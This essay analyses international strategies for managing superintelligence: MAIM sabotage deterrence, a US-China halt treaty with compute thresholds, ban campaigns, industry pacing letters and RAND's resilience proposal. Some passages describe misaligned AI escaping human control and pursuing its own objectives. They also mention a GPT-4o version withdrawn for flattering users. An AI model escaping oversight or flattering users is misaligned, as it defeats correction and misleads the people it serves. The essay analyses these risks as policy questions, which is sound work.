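He also finds the reasoning circular. States are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but they can't credibly threaten to punish a violation that they would need inspections to detect. They could instead threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI, but that would be much closer to blackmail. The problem seems less serious while espionage still works, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as "remarkably lax". It would become more serious if the laboratories improved their security.

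Sabotage may only delay a project, since developers can return to an earlier saved version of a model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, but both kept advancing at a slower pace. He admits that the sample is small. The exercises also show only how players expect sabotage to work.

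The threat of delay alone may not deter anyone when the prize is so large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project costs 1, dominance is worth 100, and rivals stop the project with probability *s*. Trying is worthwhile if 100(1 − *s*) > 1, so sabotage alone deters only if it succeeds more than 99% of the time. If it succeeds half the time, rivals need to add an expected punishment of more than 49. Abecassis also concludes that MAIM would have to rely on threats of broader punishment, which are more likely to escalate. He allows that the prospect of losing a huge investment might deter cautious leaders, even where the odds favour going ahead.

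His remedy is to apply the threat much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. These are easier to watch and stop, but stopping them would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. The threat would then hold back advanced AI development as a whole, which is close to enforcing a halt. He also suggests pairing threats with inducements, such as credible promises to share the benefits.

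### The authors' replies

Hendrycks and Khoja published their reply in September 2025, and Khoja said it perhaps made the case for deterrence better than the original paper. They argue that much of the criticism applies to any race to superintelligence, because poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make governments nervous with or without MAIM. Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these words better describe the pursuit of total dominance, and that sabotaging such a bid can be self-defence.

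They don't think deterrence needs exact red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival appears keen to test that threshold. They concede that a term as vague as "AGI" would be useless as a red line, but say governments can start with a rough line and clarify it through continuing talks. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. If it turned out to be too fast, inspections could support earlier lines with a wider margin of safety, a position much closer to Abecassis's.

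Rehman and colleagues also objected that a state loses about as much by abandoning its project as by having rivals destroy it, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if the state does continue. The state has to spend money on protection instead of research, and it may choose slower methods if rivals reserve their most severe threats for recursion. If it fortifies its data centres and refuses inspections, it also reveals its intentions. These are reasons to expect a slower race, which is a weaker claim than the original paper made. Hendrycks and Khoja still doubt that any state would continue despite the threat.

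Their account of the default has changed too. In March 2025, Hendrycks and his co-authors wrote that the threat of sabotage "stabilizes the strategic landscape without lengthy treaty negotiations". By September, Hendrycks and Khoja were calling the default "unstructured preemption" and wrote that rational states couldn't avoid escalation without cooperative measures. They still say that a minimal form of MAIM needs no new treaty, but the more stable forms include verification and enforcement. The later version seems more plausible, but it makes MAIM less of an alternative to negotiation, since rivals would have to negotiate much of what now makes it stable.

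### Giving many states the power to stop a project

A 2026 proposal for "multi-sovereign" deterrence takes the idea of a joint off-switch much further. A new international organisation would gather most of the world's frontier computing power into a few secure sites and develop AI there while its member states monitored the work. A large enough minority of members, perhaps 30%, could shut the computers down remotely. States with the military means would also keep the ability to strike the sites as a last resort if the wrong people took control of the organisation.

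The low voting threshold is meant to prevent a few powerful states from shielding a dangerous project. Smaller countries would gain real influence, which under the original MAIM belongs mostly to states with strong intelligence services and cyber forces. Members would also have inspectors' access from the start, which would remove the circularity that Abecassis found.

The plan would be hard to put into effect. Countries such as France and Britain would first form a smaller coalition, then press the United States and China to join, partly by announcing in advance when they might intervene against dangerous AI projects. Its author is unsure whether this would do more good than harm. The two leading powers would have to give up control of most of their advanced computers and let a minority of other states switch them off, a far larger concession than leaving data centres unfortified. Governments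 willing to accept that could probably also agree to a halt.

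## Agreeing to halt or slow development

A negotiated limit would specify in advance what nobody may build, so governments would not have to guess what a rival will tolerate. Most proponents of such a limit think nobody can win a race to superintelligence. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, a June 2026 essay in Persuasion, contrasts superintelligence with nuclear weapons, which remain tools under human control. It argues that a superintelligent system would pursue its own objectives, so building one would not give a government the dominance it sought and would endanger its own country as much as any other.

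A halt by a single company or country doesn't help much. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI developers who increasingly expect to need a slowdown, though each would lose ground by slowing down first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed plan for a halt. It estimates that a Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States paused by itself, and that the next developer might take a couple of years if the United States and China paused together without restricting anyone else.

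### A draft agreement led by the United States and China

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the plan in November 2025. One of them, David Abecassis, also wrote the critique of MAIM in which he suggested aiming threats at chips and data centres instead of waiting for dangerous research. The draft agreement also targets chips and data centres, but by treaty. Its fifteen articles come with commentary and historical precedents, and the drafters describe many of the numbers as guesses.

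They rank loss of control first among the risks because they think humanity might not survive an AI system that could permanently disempower people. They think humanity would probably survive mass unemployment, engineered pandemics, surveillance states and wars over capabilities that undermine deterrence, though all of these could be catastrophic. They write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and argue that no other industry would be allowed to run such a risk.

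They say much less about stability between states. They write that a halt would also be an effective tool against geopolitical destabilisation, so people who don't worry about misaligned AI could still support one. They don't explain how this would work, but the bargaining models of Fearon and Powell suggest an answer. In those models, a declining state attacks because it expects to be much weaker later. If neither side can build superintelligence, that particular shift in power never happens, so neither side has that reason to attack early. This reasoning holds only if both governments comply and each believes that the other is complying.

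An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Every proactive decision would need the approval of both, and either could veto the work of the technical body under the council. The head of that body could change the limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Other countries could join but would not get a vote. The drafters expect most to join, because the two leading powers would press them to and because only members could buy AI chips freely. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

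### The limits on computing and research

The main limit applies to the arithmetic that goes into training a model, which developers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP):

- Training above 10²⁴ FLOP is banned.
- Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Training below 10²² FLOP needs no permission.
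- Further training of models that predate the agreement is banned above 10²³ FLOP.

The ban would apply to training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less computing than developers were already using by 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and between 50 and 100 existing models had passed the threshold. People could keep using those models but could not legally improve them much. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a system can do, but they limit computing instead because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

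Inspectors can count FLOP only if they know where the chips are. Each member would therefore have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a facility that it had declared to the coalition. (The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were. The limit is 16 because that many H100s, running at a realistic but optimistic efficiency, take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so training a forbidden model on a hidden cluster just under the limit would be impractical.

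Intelligence services can easily find a site with 100,000 chips and can probably find one with 10,000. The drafters are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think those with fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find. The rule therefore covers clusters far smaller than those satellites are likely to reveal. Finding these depends on sales records, whistleblowers and each country's own police.

Inspectors would then check whether the chips were running existing models, which would be allowed, or training new ones. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so slow cables could rule out most training. If inspectors couldn't tell which the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory, and could cap production so that no member built up enough spare capacity for a quick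 breakout.

The draft also restricts research, which it describes as controversial and normally a bad idea. It gives the reason that better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 40 in five years (10,000 divided by 3⁵), few enough to hide. Progress can also come in jumps. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone saved about two years' worth of computing.

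The restrictions proposed by Scher and colleagues cover methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of spreading training across many small sites, and the design of better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make it feasible to interview many of them and to place auditors in high-risk organisations. They concede that a handful of people with ordinary computers could still work on a new approach unnoticed. This looks like the weakest part of the scheme, because such work wouldn't use the large amounts of electricity that help reveal a data centre.

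In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing AI systems were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running, so inspectors could concentrate on training. That assumption may no longer hold. Less than a year later, employees of the leading AI companies wrote publicly that those companies believed they might be close to automating AI research. If the assumption is now wrong, a ban on training would not be enough, and inspectors would also have to monitor what existing models were working on. Scher and colleagues warn that such monitoring could become impossible if AI advanced far enough before a halt.

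### How a halt would begin and end

The agreement has no end date, and the drafters expect it might have to last for decades. They suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) has a record of success over many years and experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence. Strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored development project would also have to be in place. Governments could add their own conditions, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment. They write that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might be too short.

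These conditions leave a lot to judgement. Under the council's voting rule, both governments must agree to any amendment, so either could prolong the halt after the other thought it had served its purpose. The government that expected to lose a renewed race would have a reason to do so. The other could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

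Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to sign such an agreement, so they outline steps toward one. The two countries would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, and announce large training runs in advance. After that, they would negotiate limits and try out the inspections on each other before other states joined.

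Arms control has often grown in this way. But the path is hard to reconcile with the drafters' argument that every year of delay leaves more chips to find and makes secret government data centres more likely. They call the sequence hypothetical and don't recommend it outright. They also acknowledge that under a full agreement the world would forgo some useful AI, industry would lose money, inspectors might leak secrets, and the United States would give up its technological lead.

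### Other calls for prohibition

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It has the same computing limits as the November agreement and much of the same wording, but it distributes power quite differently. A new International Superintelligence Agency would answer to a conference in which every member state had one vote. The agency's council would have 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states, and would make most decisions by majority vote.

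Under the book's draft, a majority of that council could send inspectors to a suspicious site in Nevada over American objections. Under the later November agreement, a surprise inspection needs the consent of both the United States and China, so each could block one on its own soil. The agency in the book's draft would also keep details of declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation, whereas under the November agreement it would pass everything to Washington and Beijing. The November agreement is less fair to smaller countries, but it seems more likely to win the support of the United States and China, and no halt could work without them.

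Many more people have endorsed a much shorter text, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports going ahead. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October 2025 and named Steve Bannon as another signatory. The institute's list has since grown to 71,390 signatures. The statement doesn't mention inspectors or penalties, or define when an AI project becomes an attempt at superintelligence, which probably made it easier for people who disagree about nearly everything else to sign. The requirement for public support goes further than MIRI's draft, because the public could keep the ban in place even after scientists had declared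 the technology safe.

By September 2026, proposals to halt or restrict superintelligence had reached legislatures. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in the United States and Britain. The British bill, from the MP Alex Sobel, would ban superintelligence in Britain and require the government to champion an international ban. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support it, but the government replied that it was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

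The bill originated with ControlAI, a campaign group. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, set out his own plan that month in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. He rejects a global regulator and wants strong countries to ban superintelligence at home, make bilateral agreements with others, and ensure that nobody else builds it. "Credible deterrence" would support those agreements, and the West's control over advanced chips would help to verify compliance. Other AI development, including for defence, would continue.

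A coalition of the United States and its allies would be quicker to start than a world treaty. Control over the chip supply lets the coalition pressure a country by denying it hardware, but doesn't reveal what that country is doing with the chips it already has. China would also find the coalition much less reassuring than an agreement in which it held a veto.

### Pacing instead of stopping

The proposals that AI companies supported in 2026 are weaker. On 28 July, employees of the leading developers published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,200 a day later. Fortune (2026) named Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the letter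 and endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic as companies.

The letter's only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories warn that automated research could accelerate AI beyond human understanding or control, and that competition stops any one company or country from holding back. Automated research is also what Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter through MAIM.

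People who signed the letter wanted the tools for different purposes. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban", while a colleague who signed as viemccoy opposed stopping and hoped for many superintelligences. Soares thought the letter understated the danger. He argued that security measures and oversight would be useless against self-improving machines, and that engineers who disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse would close it. thezvi replied that the letter was deliberately vague and had won signatures that a blunter text would have lost.

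In September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published an appeal from the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws. They asked the companies to agree on a common pace immediately and keep to it until progress on safety was demonstrably ahead of progress on capability. Their proposal would limit development sooner than the employees' letter would, but only the companies' own agreement would bind them.

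On 12 September, Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* describes it as a call for a global slowdown and quotes his statement that the risks now require "even more prudence". The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step. According to *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, independent auditors would permanently have the same access to Anthropic's systems as its employees. The heads of OpenAI and xAI backed the essay. Within two days, President Trump dismissed the need for such controls.

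Auditors inside American companies could tell the American public a good deal, but they would tell Beijing very little unless it had some say in choosing them. The one step Anthropic has taken therefore does not yet address a rival's fear. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute made a broader complaint when leaders at the United Nations took up the theme later that month. In *Statement* (2026), he welcomed the calls for pacing but wanted practical solutions to match the urgency.

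| Proposal | What it limits | For how long | Who checks | What happens to violators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs, unmonitored chip clusters, research towards superintelligence | Until experts agree that alignment works, possibly decades | American and Chinese inspectors, a technical body, intelligence services | Sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes |
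| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | Large training runs and unmonitored chip clusters, at the same thresholds | While "present conditions" last | A new international agency | A dispute procedure, then "Protective Actions" |
| Future of Life Institute's statement | Superintelligence | Until scientists and the public accept it | Not stated | Not stated |
| Miotti | Superintelligence, but not other AI | No end date | Governments in the coalition | "Credible deterrence" |
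| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet | Not stated | Tools still to be developed | Not stated |
| Amodei's essay | The speed of frontier development | A slower pace, not a stop | Auditors inside companies | Nothing binding so far |

Miotti's claim that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat" seems too strong. His allies at MIRI accept that even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, and a slowdown could provide some of the same extra time. A slowdown might also make war less likely. In Powell's models, fighting starts when power shifts too much in a single period for the two sides to adjust their bargain. If the United States and China both developed AI at half the speed, each year's shift would presumably be smaller. This argument works only if both countries slow down. It may be the best argument for pacing on grounds of strategic stability, but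 the employees' letter doesn't mention it.

### When a treaty authorises force

Article XII of the November agreement allows members to bomb data centres, so the agreement can look like MAIM in treaty form. A member may take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that somebody is breaking the limits in order to build superintelligence, or is about to. Except in an emergency, it must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may then sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. It must state publicly what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop. It may not use the attack to take territory or change a government, and the other members promise not to retaliate.

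Scher and colleagues state the conditions for an attack because they think deterrence is essential to the agreement, and because written conditions may prevent abuse. They call such attacks pre-emptive, although most would be preventive.

The main benefit for members is that they can show they have done nothing to deserve an attack. The agreement's published numbers and on-site inspections address much of Abecassis's complaint that MAIM lacks a clear red line that anyone can monitor. Members still face a threat, but they can control whether it applies to them by following the rules.

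The threshold is also very low. The agreement presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its training limits aims at superintelligence. That would include a secret run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than DeepSeek used for V3, a model that threatened nobody's survival. The requirement that force be necessary and proportionate should rule out an airstrike over one such run, but the attacker would make the initial judgement of what is proportionate and could cite the presumption as legal justification.

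The rule has no independent judge in a dispute between the United States and China. Each country can veto an inspection of its own territory. Because the council works by consensus, each can apparently also block a finding that it broke the agreement or attacked the other without good reason. In a serious dispute, both governments would rely on their own intelligence and their own reading of the text. Their position would be much the same as without a treaty, except that they would have years of inspection reports.

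The promise not to retaliate has a similar weakness. Even a small chance of nuclear retaliation can make a strike on data centres not worth the risk, so a promise that lowered this chance would make the threat to strike more believable. It would also make a mistaken strike less dangerous. But the promise matters most when it comes from the state under attack, and if that state has in fact violated the agreement, it has already broken a more important promise. Other members are more likely to keep their promises, so a violator could probably not count on allies to retaliate on its behalf.

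A treaty ordinarily binds only the states that accept it, but the agreement allows attacks on non-members and requires members to deny them AI chips. A country such as Brazil could join and use chips under supervision, without a vote on the council, or stay out and have trouble buying any. Either way, the limits would apply to it in practice. Scher and colleagues justify attacks on non-members by the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is hard to describe as one. A government that had not agreed to the limits would probably call a strike on its data centre aggression.

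They cite the Stuxnet worm, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the June 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear sites as precedents for force. None of the targets had nuclear weapons. They also mention North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006, and they describe sanctions as the response. A nuclear-armed state that stayed outside the agreement, as Russia or India might, would be about as dangerous to attack as China is under MAIM, but it would face the United States and China acting together. If China stayed outside, as it could under Miotti's plan, the agreed rule would bind only one side, and the threat against China would be much the same as under MAIM.

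## Building it first as the safer course

Some supporters of being the first to build superintelligence argue that moving quickly would be more stable than holding back, not just that a race is unavoidable. They think a large lead would discourage challengers and leave time for safety work, and that a quick transition would shorten the period when governments might misjudge one another. They also think a country that held back alone would hand power to a less scrupulous rival. Governments can't always act on all three arguments at once.

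### A lead large enough to spend

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript released on 4 June 2024, that a large lead would make it safer to build superintelligence first. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. Kannegieter (2024), writing in Lawfare, thought the manuscript's claims that AGI was imminent rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

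In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner expects that developers will need to slow down at critical moments of an intelligence explosion. They might delay for six months to check that they can still control their systems, or shift much of their computing power from making AI more capable to making it safer. A country with a two-year lead could use some of that time for such measures, but one with a two-month lead would be too afraid of being overtaken to do either.

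He also expects a large lead to make rivals give up. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer to stay out of Chinese affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if China accepted safety rules and limits on proliferation. China would have no better option, and the offer might prevent a final attempt at sabotage. His model is the nuclear nonproliferation regime, in which the United States helped other countries with peaceful nuclear technology and ultimately backed the rules with its military power. He thinks a treaty between close competitors would fail because either could break it and gain a decisive advantage within months.

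Many objections to racing are objections to a close race, and Aschenbrenner shares them. His solution is a large lead, but a lead large enough to reassure the leader would also alarm everyone else. The leader can delay for safety and still dominate only if its remaining lead is enough for a decisive advantage. Suppose it is 24 months ahead, spends 6 months on safety, and needs a 3-month lead for a decisive advantage. It would finish 18 months ahead, with six times the lead it needs. Any lead that meets the leader's condition also leaves the rival unsafe. If a decisive advantage required a three-year lead, a two-year lead would be much less frightening, but it also wouldn't let Washington dictate the terms.

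The delay gives the rival another six months to act while its missiles and hackers are still effective. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that the incentives for first strikes will be "tremendous", at least initially, and that states will want to disable an enemy's superintelligence clusters before that enemy gains a permanent lead. Those incentives alone do not establish how likely a nuclear-armed rival is to attack.

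His proposed deal also faces the commitment problem. The United States would promise not to interfere just as it was gaining the power to break that promise. An earlier promise would be easier to believe, but China would then have less reason to accept that it had lost. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner seems to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without a preventive war, and then either intimidate Beijing or overthrow its government with acceptable losses.

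The leader also might not spend its lead on safety. OpenAI had committed 20% of its secured computing power to Aschenbrenner's former team. It disbanded the team in 2024 and, according to press reports cited in *Against racing to AGI*, never kept the commitment.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, gives more evidence in "Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster", a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Companies typically gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage accepts that better testing procedures explain part of the change, but if they explained all of it, he would expect companies to fix more known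 or easily discoverable problems before release. As an example of such a problem, he cites a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had to withdraw because it flattered its users.

The companies in these examples were competing largely with one another, so an American lead over China wouldn't by itself have given them more time. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore works only if someone can make all the leading American developers slow down together. A single national project might do that, but it would also give a rival one obvious target.

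### Shortening the uncertain years

In "Racing Toward Clarity", another chapter of the same collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues for speed. She starts from the security dilemma, as Robert Jervis described it in 1978, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. The problem is worst when states can't tell defence from offence. AI makes the two harder to tell apart because states can't easily see how far their rivals have got.

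Kreps therefore considers the "pre-AGI zone" the most dangerous time, when governments expect powerful AI but don't know how close their rivals are or what would provoke those rivals. Slow development makes this period longer. It could also produce secret systems just short of AGI that follow no common standards and fail in unpredictable ways.

She expects AGI to help once it arrives. A government could use it to predict how an adversary would interpret a blockade, or how sanctions would affect an economy. If rivals received roughly similar forecasts, they would be less likely to misread each other. She proposes that governments and companies build their own simulation platforms and voluntarily adopt shared methods for testing them, rather than rely on a single system run by the United Nations, which she considers implausible.

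Her argument about time depends on how speed changes the yearly risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the uncertain period has a 2% yearly chance of a catastrophic miscalculation. The total risk is about 33% over 20 years and about 18% over 10. But if halving the period raises the yearly risk above about 4%, the total risk goes up instead of down. At 5% a year, for example, it is about 40% over 10 years.

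Brundage gives several reasons to think that speed would raise the yearly risk. The superpowers needed many years to develop the ideas, military contacts and confidence-building measures that made the Cold War somewhat stable, and they set up a hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis. AI, however, could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. He also fears a "flash war", named after the stock market's flash crash of 2010, in which automated military systems escalate against each other before human leaders understand what is happening. James Fearon doubts that AGI will undo nuclear deterrence, but he also considers it plausible that shorter timelines would be more destabilising, because governments might panic.

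Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, but Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable task that people do on a computer, better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is even roughly right, acceleration could shorten the uncertain period only slightly, while leaving governments even less time to prepare.

Kreps's historical example doesn't quite fit her conclusion. She cites the crises over Korea, Berlin and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 to show how uncertainty causes danger. But all of them happened after the atomic bomb was built, when governments were still unsure of each other's forces and intentions. The arrival of AGI might likewise begin a period of ambiguity instead of ending one.

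Clarity about who is winning could also prompt an attack. In the earlier worked example of preventive war, a trailing state that was certain of its rival's dominance would accept eight times the losses from war that it would accept if it saw only a one-in-eight chance of that dominance. Uncertainty protects the leader in that case. Better information would help if it showed that neither state was close to a decisive advantage, or that a feared project was failing, but it would be dangerous if it showed that one side's AI was rapidly improving itself and the other side couldn't catch up.

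Kreps argues for something more limited than a race for dominance. She assumes that governments and competing companies can follow progress through published evaluations, the scale of training and similar signs, and she wants states to treat AGI as shared infrastructure rather than a secret weapon. She admits that a state hoping for a temporary edge, possibly China, might prefer secrecy. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to lock down its laboratories so that China can't steal the American lead. The United States could hardly follow both pieces of advice, because openness would make its lead easier to copy and secrecy would prolong the ambiguity that Kreps considers most dangerous.

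### The cost of holding back alone

A government might accept all these risks because it fears what its rival would do with superintelligence. Aschenbrenner describes a dictator with robot police, nearly perfect lie detection and an army that could never mutiny. Coups and popular revolts have threatened dictators before, but this one could stay in power indefinitely. If China would build superintelligence anyway, American restraint would only let China get it first.

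*Against racing to AGI* represents this reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma and then argues against it. If neither state races, each receives a payoff of 3. A state that races alone receives 4 and leaves the other with 0, and if both race, each receives 2. Each state therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither raced than if both did.

AI companies face a similar choice. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026, Connor Martin writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. He also describes a fatalistic belief in the industry that if people can invent this technology, somebody will. In 2025, Brundage noted that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed the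 companies to relax their safeguards if competitors did so.

Some supporters of rapid development add that holding back wouldn't make anyone much safer. Alignment researchers need advanced systems to study and hope to use them as research assistants, so slowing AI development might also slow their work. This is a reasonable objection to stopping too early. But researchers also need time with each system before the next one replaces it, and a race reduces that time. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing would also draw money away from safety research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it.

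The case against unilateral restraint is fairly strong, and supporters of a halt largely accept it. Scher and colleagues think an American pause alone might gain only about six months. But this case doesn't apply to restraint that both sides can verify. In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better under mutual restraint than in a race. Brundage proposes keeping competition but limiting it through common safety and security standards, ways to verify compliance, and incentives such as access to advanced chips. Supporters of racing also usually assume that the rival is already racing or is likely to start, which is disputed in China's case.

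The more scrupulous state might not stay that way. Aschenbrenner prefers democracies because competition and dissent help them correct their mistakes, but he also writes that it will be "difficult for anyone to resist the terrible temptation to use this power". Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly could help a dictator take power in the United States, and a state with a monopoly might also be more likely to attack than the rivals it had overtaken.

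### The official American position

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress but doesn't set policy, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". But the plan also supports open-weight models, which anyone can download, including people in China, whereas a secret project to build superintelligence would have to withhold its models' weights.

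Later orders also pursue a general technological lead. The 2025 order that created the Genesis Mission describes "a race for global technology dominance" in AI (text reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*). The mission is meant to use AI to speed up scientific discovery, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Signs EO Establishing Genesis Mission to Bolster AI Use*. A June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), credited American leadership to the country's AI industry and its refusal to impose "overly burdensome regulation". The Federal Register version (2026) refers to "global AI dominance" and to working with private companies, largely on cybersecurity.

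On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slower pace, President Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). He acknowledged that some regulation might be necessary but gave no details, and suggested that winning would itself help with the risks.

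On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that AI should be called "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" made it sound fake, according to Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'*. A week later he signed an order replacing the official term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Since then, "Super Intelligence" in American statements has usually meant AI in general.

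On 19 November, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but needed careful management. He opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

A government can seek a general lead in AI without deciding to build a superintelligence, by helping companies to build better AI, sell it abroad and use it throughout the economy. *Against racing to AGI* says that a state is racing only if its decisions about frontier AI are driven mainly by the aim of reaching AGI before others. American policy doesn't fit that description well. Rendall and colleagues point out that the US government has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, and has even allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

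The difference matters for stability because a broad economic lead would probably grow gradually and leave a rival time to respond, whereas a dedicated project might produce a sudden military advantage. But private companies could still build superintelligence under a policy of seeking only a general lead. Chinese officials may find it hard to rely on the distinction while those companies openly pursue that goal, the American government promises not to hold them back, and its president calls the United States "the world leader in superintelligence".

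## Reassurance and resilience instead of a halt

A rival's fear of superintelligence could start a war even if it was groundless. Some analysts therefore want the United States to reassure its rivals and make itself harder to attack, without slowing AI development. Several work at RAND, an American research institute known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy.

### A gradual and uneven transition

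In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay from February 2026, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps. He also expects it to be jagged, far ahead of people in some fields and much less useful in others. Biology and strategic decision-making may be too complicated for even a very intelligent system to master quickly, and new discoveries still need testing and manufacturing. If he is right, there will be no single moment at which one state could dominate the rest. In Powell's models of war, a gradual shift in power like this gives states time to adjust their bargain.

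Mazarr worries more about a series of smaller dangers. Terrorists might use AI to design a pathogen, criminals might attack a power grid, or a model might cause serious harm on its own. Few of these threats would come from another great power, and attacking a rival's data centres wouldn't remove them.

He calls his alternative to MAIM "Resilient Equilibrium". It has four parts:

- The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and cooperate on dangers they share, such as AI-designed biological weapons.
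- The United States gathers better intelligence on AI projects abroad and learns to trace AI-enabled attacks to their source.
- It keeps investing in AI so that it doesn't fall decisively behind.
- It prepares to withstand attacks and accidents. It would hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure, and also improve cybersecurity and disaster recovery throughout society.

Mazarr considers the last part the most important. He also doubts that MAIM's threats are feasible, and argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to win by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first. He would rather ensure that any attacker faces retaliation.

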